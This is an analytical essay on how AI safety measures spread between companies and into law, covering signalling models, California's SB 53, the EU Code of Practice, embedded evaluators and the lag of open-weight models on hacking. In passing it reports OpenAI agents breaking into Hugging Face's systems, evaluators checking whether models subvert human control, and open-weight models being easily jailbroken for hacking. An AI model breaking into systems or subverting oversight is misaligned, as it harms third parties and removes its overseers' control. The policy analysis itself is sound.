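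A leader with no compliance cost loses nothing by adopting the technology early and alone. If its cost is 12.5%, its profit falls by 44, to 56, until the rule arrives, and it gains 27 afterward. Adopting early is then worthwhile only if the period after regulation matters at least about 1.65 times as much to the firm as the period before. Below that ratio, only a firm with low costs adopts early, so the government can safely infer that compliance is cheap. Above it, a firm with high costs may also adopt early to bring about a rule that hurts its rival more.

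The government then has to discount what it sees. By Bayes' rule, once it has seen a firm adopt early,

chance that compliance is cheap = p ÷ (p + b × (1 − p))

where p is the chance it gave to cheap compliance beforehand and b is the probability that a firm with high costs would adopt anyway. Suppose p is 30%. If b is zero, early adoption proves that compliance is cheap. If b is 20%, the chance rises only to 68%, and if b is 100%, it stays at 30% and the government has learned nothing. With an intermediate value of b, the government will sometimes impose a rule that does more harm than good.

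Denicolò calls the conditions for his result restrictive. The leading firm must profit from the rule even if its own costs rise, and it must give enough weight to future profits. The rule must be worth having only if compliance is cheap, and the government must initially be too doubtful to regulate.

He offers two cases that seem to fit. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner gasoline, EC-X, in the 1980s and asked California's Air Resources Board to consider it as the basis for its 1996 standards. When the board introduced stricter gasoline rules in 1992, the industry association strongly opposed them and Arco supported them. The industry became more concentrated afterwards, which suggests that Arco gained from its rivals' higher costs. The chemical company DuPont made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer. By the mid-1980s it had left an alliance of CFC producers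 and begun to lobby for tighter regulation. The main international agreement to cut CFCs, the Montreal Protocol, followed in 1987. DuPont held patents on substitutes and gained substantial market power once tighter rules came in.

In both cases the regulator had an ally inside the industry, but the public was left with a less competitive market as a result. The AI case differs partly because Anthropic adopted its filters as a precaution against catastrophe, and a company with that motive might well adopt an expensive measure. In the formula, b is high, so Anthropic's use of the filters is weak evidence that they are cheap. The published measurements are better evidence, especially where outsiders can test them. By publishing its method, Anthropic also gave up some of the advantage that patents gave DuPont, so legislators have a little less reason to suspect that it supports regulation to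 burden rivals.

### What California took from the companies

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds and the risks of using a model inside the company. California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow their own framework.

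The legislature acknowledged in the law itself that it drew on the companies' example. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, includes a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice. The legislature made the practice compulsory because it found that not all developers report consistently or fully enough. The sponsors said much the same in their letter of support.

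The sponsors named other sources for the individual duties. They traced the requirements on internal use and cybersecurity to the expert group's report, and other requirements to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from Stanford University. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, also credited the report. The record shows that California took the idea of a published framework from the companies, but it does not show that the state took any particular clause from a particular company. The experts may have learned from company frameworks, in which case the companies influenced the requirements indirectly.

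### What the European Union took

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with weapons or loss of control. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows it meets the Act's requirements. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), from the European think tank interface, contrasts the Code with the Seoul commitments, a set of company pledges on AI safety, because a binding law backs the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission published the final text on July 10, 2025, and has confirmed with the AI Board, which advises on the Act, that the Code is an adequate tool for compliance. The Act's rules for these models took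 effect on August 2, 2025.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists the sources its drafters used. They were guided mainly by the EU AI Act, which told them to take account of international approaches. They also used the literature on AI governance, earlier EU codes such as the one on disinformation, their own expertise, and nearly 430 submissions. The draft does not list company frameworks separately, though these could fall under several of those categories.

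One passage in the draft closely resembles the Carnegie essay, published two months earlier. The essay's formula is that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place. The European drafters suggested "if-then" requirements under which, if a model has capability X, "Y risk mitigations must be in place". They cite no source for the phrase at that point, so the resemblance doesn't prove they borrowed it, though coincidence seems unlikely. The ideas were circulating among a small group of people who worked with companies, research institutes and governments.

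The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each company to have a framework that sets out tiers of risk and the safeguards needed at each. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who commented on drafts of the Code, says the required framework is similar to the companies' existing policies, but that the Code goes further. It makes every company address four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. At the time, no company's framework covered all four comprehensively. Anthropic's left out manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. The Code also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, whereas most had only compared test results with thresholds.

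The table compares both measures with the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by September 2024, as the Carnegie essay describes them.

| Element | Company frameworks in 2024 | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | All three companies define levels of dangerous capability | Developer describes how it defines and assesses thresholds | Developer sets and justifies tiers of risk |
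| Safeguards for each threshold | Anthropic and OpenAI assign them in advance; Google DeepMind decides case by case | Developer describes how it applies safeguards after an assessment | Developer describes the safeguards each tier would require |
| Protection of model weights | Anthropic and Google DeepMind use guidelines from RAND | Developer describes its cybersecurity practices | Developer states which attackers its security should stop |
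| Outside checks | Two companies intend to commission audits | Developer describes how it uses third parties | Independent evaluators test models |
| Halting when safeguards aren't ready | All three companies provide for it, though Google DeepMind allows alternatives | Developer describes how it reviews safeguards before release; no duty to halt | Developer adds safeguards until it judges the risk acceptable |

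The Code could also give legal effect to safeguards that a single company adopts later. It requires frameworks to be at least "state-of-the-art", and its recitals add that managing systemic risk will often mean adopting at least the state of the art. They also call for recognizing more efficient methods that work equally well and considering them for wider use. A company that builds a better filter may therefore raise what the EU expects of the other signatories without new legislation. SB 53 has a weaker counterpart, since developers must describe how they incorporate standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which wouldn't include a safeguard that only one company uses.

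### New York and the limits of the record

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026), also requires developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic lists it with SB 53 and the EU Code among the policies that voluntary standards helped to inform. GovAI's Williams and Freund go further in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describing company frameworks as a foundation for all three measures. Neither source quotes anyone who drafted the measures.

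Anthropic has an interest in taking credit. Williams and Freund have less of one, and their view is probably informed, since they thank one of the Code's vice-chairs for comments. The finding in California's statute broadly confirms their view. For New York and the EU, the evidence is still a resemblance and the word of people close to the process.

### Publishing is compulsory, the safeguards are not

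California's law doesn't require developers to install a filter, and it doesn't specify how strong a filter should be. The Senate's analysts described the bill as a transparency measure that does not dictate safety standards. The EU Code is more demanding, but according to Papadatos it still lets companies define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. He contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

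The strongest promise in the early frameworks was to halt when safeguards weren't ready, but California did not write it into law. SB 1047 contained a rough equivalent, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but the bill was vetoed. Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause in February 2026, which it couldn't have done alone if the commitment had been law.

SB 53 also makes it riskier to write an ambitious framework, because a developer can be fined for falling short of its own promises, and one that promises little can comply easily. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, alongside the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Nothing suggests that it did this to escape penalties, but any company could put the minimum in its legal document and its more ambitious commitments in another. The law does make it harder to weaken a framework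 quietly, since a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

Transparency rules may be worth more for the evidence they produce than for any risk they remove directly. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they report to the office. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From January 2027 the office will publish annual summaries of these incidents, so legislators could learn about failures that companies would rather not discuss.

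The definition of an incident is narrow, however. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, and a jailbreak that defeats a filter doesn't count if nobody has been harmed. Reporting these near misses would be voluntary, so legislators are still likely to learn more about how filters fail from Anthropic's published attack tests than from the compulsory reports.

### Why the thresholds persuaded few people

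Anthropic hoped its thresholds would encourage safeguards beyond its own. Once a model crossed one, the company would install the protections and then use its test results to urge other companies and governments to do the same. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that this had happened only to a small extent. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it couldn't tell whether they had crossed them.

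Much of the difficulty comes from the tests. The Carnegie essay describes an ideal experiment for biological weapons, in which determined novices with basic equipment try to make a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can run it, because it would produce real weapons. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most developers therefore use quick tests that are deliberately easier than the real task, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be.

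These tests were therefore useful only until models like Anthropic's began to pass them. By the time a longer laboratory trial finishes, developers have released more powerful models, and critics can dismiss the result as out of date.

Williams and Freund also point to an incentive problem. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could commit Anthropic to very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so it had a reason not to declare one. Anthropic did not always act on that incentive, as its precautionary use of the ASL-3 protections shows. But a law that relied on companies to announce when they had crossed a threshold would give less cautious developers the same incentive. Legislators who want thresholds to trigger duties probably need better tests and an independent body to run them.

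Anthropic has since changed the evidence it offers. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which estimates the overall risk from its models and describes the gaps between its own safeguards and those it thinks the whole industry needs. It hopes that publicizing the gaps will lead to better policy. A legislator could use such a report even if no model has clearly crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to redact, with independent review only in narrow circumstances.

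Better evidence might not have been enough in Washington. Anthropic wrote in the same post that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that federal discussions of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction. California has tried to fill some of the gap. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes companies can't make these safeguards work alone, it should press harder for regulation than it has.

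### Voluntary measures that forestall law

A company may also adopt a safeguard that goes beyond current rules to persuade the government that tighter ones are unnecessary, or to steer it towards regulation that is mild or otherwise suits the company. This is one of the main alternatives to the signalling theory.

The two theories predict different conduct once a bill appears. A firm that is signalling welcomes the rule and may lobby for it, as Arco and DuPont did, while a firm that is trying to forestall regulation would prefer no rule. Timing alone doesn't show which motive a firm had. Denicolò cites research by Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell on US appliance-efficiency rules of 1987 and air pollution rules of 1990. In both cases firms improved their products or processes before the rules tightened, but it was hard to tell whether they wanted to influence the standards or were only preparing for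 them. Firms may also have succeeded in weakening a law that passed, which is hard to detect because nobody can observe the stricter law that might have passed instead.

The AI laws fit both theories to some extent. California enacted the part of the 2024 agenda that large developers already followed and left out the audits and the release ban. In Europe, civil society groups complained that the Code's drafters had deferred too much to technology companies, while industry groups called the Code too restrictive, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said model providers had "obtained important concessions".

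The voluntary frameworks probably have not kept California from passing a stronger law. Newsom had already vetoed one while frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were in place, citing a lack of evidence. Without the frameworks, SB 53's supporters would have lost their best answer to the charge that it was impractical, and California would more likely have passed no law than a stronger one. The frameworks may do more harm later if legislators decide that a rule most large developers can meet without effort is enough. The Carnegie essay warned against this in 2024, arguing that AI developers should ultimately face stricter rules than they would set for themselves.

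The White House accord of September 2026, which has no penalties, is a more plausible case of forestalling regulation. The signatories, and members of Congress who would rather not regulate, can now answer a proposal for compulsory audits by saying that the signatories have already agreed to audits.

However, companies have little reason to head off a law that nobody expects to pass, and Anthropic had described the prospects for federal action as poor only seven months earlier. The accord could also serve as a trial run for legislation. If the signatories carry out the audits and publish the results, legislators would have a tested procedure and an idea of its cost, as they did with safety frameworks. The signatories' intentions should become clearer if Congress considers a bill requiring the same audits, since a company already paying for them has little reason to oppose the bill unless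 it wants to be free to stop.

California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers report incidents under federal rules or guidance instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. This gives the state some protection against a weak federal substitute for its incident reporting rules, but not for the duty to publish and follow a framework.

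## Whether rivals copy a safeguard without being made to

Even when no law requires it, a company may adopt a rival's safeguard because its customers, staff or insurers start asking for it. A bank choosing between two AI models can ask why only one supplier screens for dangerous requests. An insurer can ask about screening on its application form and charge more to companies that don't do it. Engineers with several job offers may prefer the more careful employer. Refusing to adopt a safeguard also becomes more embarrassing as more companies adopt it.

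*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) analyses situations in which people act only once enough others have. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. In an invented example with five developers, refusing a safeguard costs a developer $3 million a year in lost goodwill for each competitor that has adopted it. The most careful developer adopts it for its own reasons. Adoption would cost the other four $2 million, $5 million, $8 million and $20 million a year. The developer facing a $2 million cost adopts to avoid losing $3 million. Refusing now costs $6 million, so the developer facing $5 million adopts. That raises the cost of refusing to $9 million, so the developer facing $8 million adopts too. The last developer refuses, because adopting would cost $20 million and refusing costs $12 million.

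If the rival with the lowest adoption cost had needed to spend $4 million instead of $2 million, no rival would have copied the safeguard. One company's costs can therefore determine whether a safeguard spreads at all. The company with the highest adoption cost is the likely holdout, and it can keep supplying the people whom the others block.

There is more public evidence of pressure from staff than from customers or insurers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. But they wanted coordination, and wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Their statement is therefore better evidence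 that staff favour precautions than that they would push their own employer to go first.

### Leading by example

Hermalin's *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998) explains why people might follow an example when nobody can order them to. In its model, a team shares the proceeds of a project equally, but only one member, the leader, knows how valuable the project is. She can't persuade the others by telling them, because she gains from their work even if she is exaggerating. But she can work hard where they can see it. She wouldn't work hard on a worthless project, so the others conclude that this one is worth some effort of their own.

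A simple version of the model shows how far they follow. Each of N members chooses an effort e at a personal cost of e²/2, and each unit of effort earns the team θ. A member who knows θ and considers only his own share chooses an effort of θ/N, though an effort of θ from everyone would be best for the team. A leader who wants her effort to reveal θ chooses

leader's effort = θ × (1 + √(4N − 3)) ÷ 2N

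With three members, the leader contributes two-thirds of θ and each follower one-third. Each follower contributes a third of what would be best for the team, the same as if they had known θ all along. The team's total gain is 20% larger than if everyone had known θ, but the leader is worse off.

In Hermalin's theory, leading by example works only because the leader knows something that the followers don't. An AI company's rivals test their own models, so they probably learn little about the danger from its precautions, though they may learn what the precautions cost. Customers, legislators and job applicants know much less about the danger. The theory therefore suggests that a safeguard influences rivals mostly by informing the people those rivals depend on.

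When everyone already knows what a shared benefit is worth, going first may not help. Varian (1994), in *Sequential Contributions to Public Goods*, showed that a first mover can then commit to giving little and leave others to make up the difference. By the same reasoning, a rival has reason to do less when it sees a careful company already reducing the shared risk.

Experimenters have tested these ideas with games in which each player decides how much of a small sum of money to keep and how much to put into a common fund that pays out to everyone. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-Example and Signaling in Voluntary Contribution Games*, paired players and made a dollar in the fund equally likely to pay each of them nothing, 75 cents or $1.50.

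If each dollar given returns 75 cents to each player, a player who gives a dollar alone loses 25 cents. But if the leader's gift persuades the other player to give too, both receive $1.50 for their dollar. A follower who doesn't know the return can rule out the worthless fund after seeing the leader give. The two remaining returns, 75 cents and $1.50, average about $1.13, so following is worthwhile. In the experiment, having the leader give first raised contributions and earnings when only the leader knew the return. When both players knew it, giving first made no difference to total contributions. The followers seemed to respond to what the leader's gift revealed about the return, not to the leader's generosity.

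In *Leading by Example With and Without Exclusion Power in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007) had one member of a group contribute before the others, and everyone knew the return on contributions. Contributions rose, and they rose most when the leader could exclude members from the group. But when groups had to agree on a leader themselves, only a minority did so. An AI company that sets an example cannot exclude a rival, so the relevant effect is the weaker one, from example alone.

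Many followers give less than the leader, and some never follow. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, asked players how much they would give at each possible level of giving by others. About half gave more when others gave more, though typically less than the others did. About a third gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Companies with billions of dollars at stake may be less generous than students playing for small sums, though customers and journalists watch them far more closely.

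### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted one since, many of them using Anthropic's as a model. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed "within a few months". OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's.

Governments were also asking developers to publish their safety policies. The British government asked leading developers to do so before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul promises. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the month of the Paris summit.

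The dates fit the governments' deadlines better than Anthropic's example. However, Anthropic's policy came out about six weeks before Bletchley, so officials could point to a working version of what they wanted. METR had also developed the idea and promoted it to companies and policymakers. The order of events is therefore consistent with at least three explanations: rivals copied Anthropic, governments spread Anthropic's practice, or METR's idea reached all of them separately.

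#### The promise to pause

Rivals copied the structure of Anthropic's safety framework much more readily than its most demanding promise, which was originally not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's early frameworks also provided for halting, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that almost no company specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. OpenAI's April 2025 version also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

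Anthropic's promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund note that the first version had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version widened it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. When Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, particularly on pausing.

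There is no public sign that a rival ever held back a model because Anthropic had promised to hold back its own. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable model for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* The accident is a more likely reason for the pause than Anthropic's promise, which Anthropic had abandoned months earlier.

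### Filters against biological weapons

Anthropic says that some companies have added classifiers similar to the ones it uses to filter content about biological weapons. No summit had set a deadline for adding them, so government requests are a weaker explanation for these classifiers than for the frameworks.

But Anthropic wasn't clearly first. It published its classifier research in January 2025 but didn't activate the ASL-3 protections until May. In April, OpenAI released two models with a monitor that blocked biological and chemical requests, described in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's paper, or it may already have been working on the same problem.

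The companies also shared a reason for adding safeguards in 2025, which Bengio and colleagues attribute to inconclusive tests. Companies whose models improve at a similar rate will get such results at about the same time, and may adopt the same safeguard without copying one another.

Protection against jailbreaks also varied widely between companies in the tests by Timm and colleagues, so counting the companies that have a filter overstates how much protection has spread.

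### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's pledge to admit outside evaluators is a better test of copying, because a rival publicly promised to match it and both companies have begun to carry it out.

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders the kind of ongoing access an employee has. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He said Anthropic would do this whatever its rivals did, and he asked governments to require them to do the same.

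Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a great idea the same day and wrote that "we will do the same". Other executives welcomed the essay but said little specific about the pledge. According to The Indian Express, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors and announced a code of conduct for his company's models. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, replied that nothing prevented the companies from slowing down without government help.

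Independent researchers soon set out what the pledge should mean. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. They asked for evaluators who control their own reports, have no other significant business with the company and can disclose the limits on their access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

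The companies' opening positions fell well short of this. According to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, fearing that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic disputed that the report described all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

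#### What each company has done

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can challenge these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

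OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes further limits that journalists found. The table compares the arrangements at both companies.

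| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
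| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that uses rewards | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold information and approves which staff they may interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers |
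| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI chose more evaluators, but none has access as broad as METR's at Anthropic. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

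The restrictions on interviews matter because staff may be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the reason was their contact with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

Goodfire fits the Forum's conditions poorly. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. He welcomes the programme as a whole because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

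OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. That may prove true, as Anthropic's position improved within days in October. For now the result resembles the experiments, in which a follower responds to the leader but gives less.

#### Why OpenAI followed

Altman's same-day reply is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that one company's example influenced another. But OpenAI was also under several other pressures to act. After the Hugging Face attack, and before Amodei's essay, it had already let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate on its premises for six days in total. On 29 September it signed the White House accord, whose signatories agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In the week of the November announcement, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney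 general called a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, and reads the omission as a retreat to a weaker promise. Anthropic cited both its own pledge and the accord in October. Amodei's essay, published 17 days before the accord, may have influenced it, so Anthropic's example may have reached OpenAI both directly and through the accord.

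### Evidence that would settle who caused what

Internal documents would help most in showing why a company adopted a safeguard. Board papers or messages from the weeks before the decision could show whether executives discussed a rival's safeguard, a government deadline or an accident at their own company. Companies rarely publish such records, though California's lawsuit may bring some of OpenAI's into court.

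Comparing companies would also help. Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord too, so if it caused OpenAI to admit evaluators, those three should do so on similar terms. If only OpenAI goes that far, its chief executive's promise to match Anthropic becomes the better explanation. However, OpenAI had also suffered the most embarrassing incident, which could explain the difference instead.

Wording can also reveal copying. Two companies that face the same risk might independently decide to write down thresholds, but they are unlikely to choose the same unusual definitions or leave the same gaps. Researchers could look for such details by comparing successive versions of the frameworks.

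Researchers could also study what rivals do when a leading company drops a safeguard. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, when no summit deadline was near. If other companies soon weaken their own provisions for halting but leave the rest of their frameworks alone, Anthropic probably influenced them. Researchers could check OpenAI's new framework of November 2026, though the summer's incidents would also have affected it.

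Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is more effective and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to promise the same. Such a rule could make copying easier to trace, because a company acting under it could name the rival it was following. But the rule depends on seeing what rivals do, and companies keep many of their security measures secret.

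### Whether companies keep the promises they copy

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government since 2023. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers relied on public information, so a company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing would also score zero.

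Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks themselves, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Twelve companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best practices of all twelve would score only 52%, so by this measure copying would improve on every current framework but still leave almost half of the criteria unmet.

Both studies are limited as evidence of what companies do, because a company can write a good framework and ignore it, or take precautions it never describes. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 grades cover a wider range of behaviour, and the gap between Anthropic and companies such as xAI suggests that three years of imitation have not brought the industry to a common standard. Embedded evaluators could improve the grades considerably, because they can compare a written policy with what happens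 inside the company.

### A treaty that one side broke

States have faced the same difficulty with biological weapons. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for other countries. The country sacrificed relatively little, because it had a nuclear deterrent and its military planners doubted that the weapons were much use.

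Other countries soon matched Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons on paper. In 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, a demand that had held up negotiations. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign. Nixon's decision probably made the treaty easier to reach, although Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons before he announced it.

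The Soviet government then expanded its own programme in secret. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

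Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, report that many people in the programme believed the Americans had also continued in secret. Nixon's restraint was real, but the Soviet side had no way to confirm it, and those who wanted to carry on could treat it as a trick. The convention provided for no inspections that could have shown who was complying. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose commercial secrets.

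## How a safeguard buys time, and what the time is worth

A safeguard can prevent harm even if no rival copies it and no law requires it, because delaying a danger gives people time to prepare. A developer can delay a dangerous capability by letting only vetted organisations use the model or by pausing development.

Restricting access keeps the capability from attackers until someone else offers it with weaker protection. That provider may be a rival company or the maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Until then, defenders can use the restricted model, which gives them a head start.

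A pause withholds the capability from defenders too, and it delays the capability's first appearance by no more than the company's lead. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival. A six-week pause delays the capability by six weeks. But if the company pauses for six months, the rival gets there first, so the capability is delayed by only two months and the company ends up four months behind. This assumes the rival keeps its pace, although a pause could lead it to speed up or slow down.

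### How long a restriction lasts

The length of the head start depends mostly on how quickly open-weight models catch up, since their users can delete any filter. From January to late May 2026, these models trailed the best closed models in general ability by four months on average, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the lag in hacking skills using 70 short problems. Some were within reach of a data analyst, others usually need ten years' experience, and models had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

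The testers also had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

Other measurements fall in the same range. CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI, put GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on hacking. The groups used different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

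Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case for applying these figures. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, under Project Glasswing. It withheld the model from the public because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. An open-weight model would have matched it in early August with a lag of four months, or in early November with a lag of seven.

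Four months seems to have been too low an estimate for this model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, planned to publish the weights of its Kimi K3 at the end of July. The Decoder reported that British and American testers found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models. AISI had warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict how soon open-weight models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview made.

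A closed rival can also take away a restriction's value. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and AISI counted both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own servers and could screen requests, so attackers still faced a barrier. If OpenAI had released an equally capable model with no protection, Anthropic's restriction would have delayed attackers by about two weeks.

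When the period ends, attackers get a cheap tool with little protection. AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for the closed model it matched, on tasks that both solved every time. When DeepSeek's model refused a request, the testers usually only had to ask again. Within nine days of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it for hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

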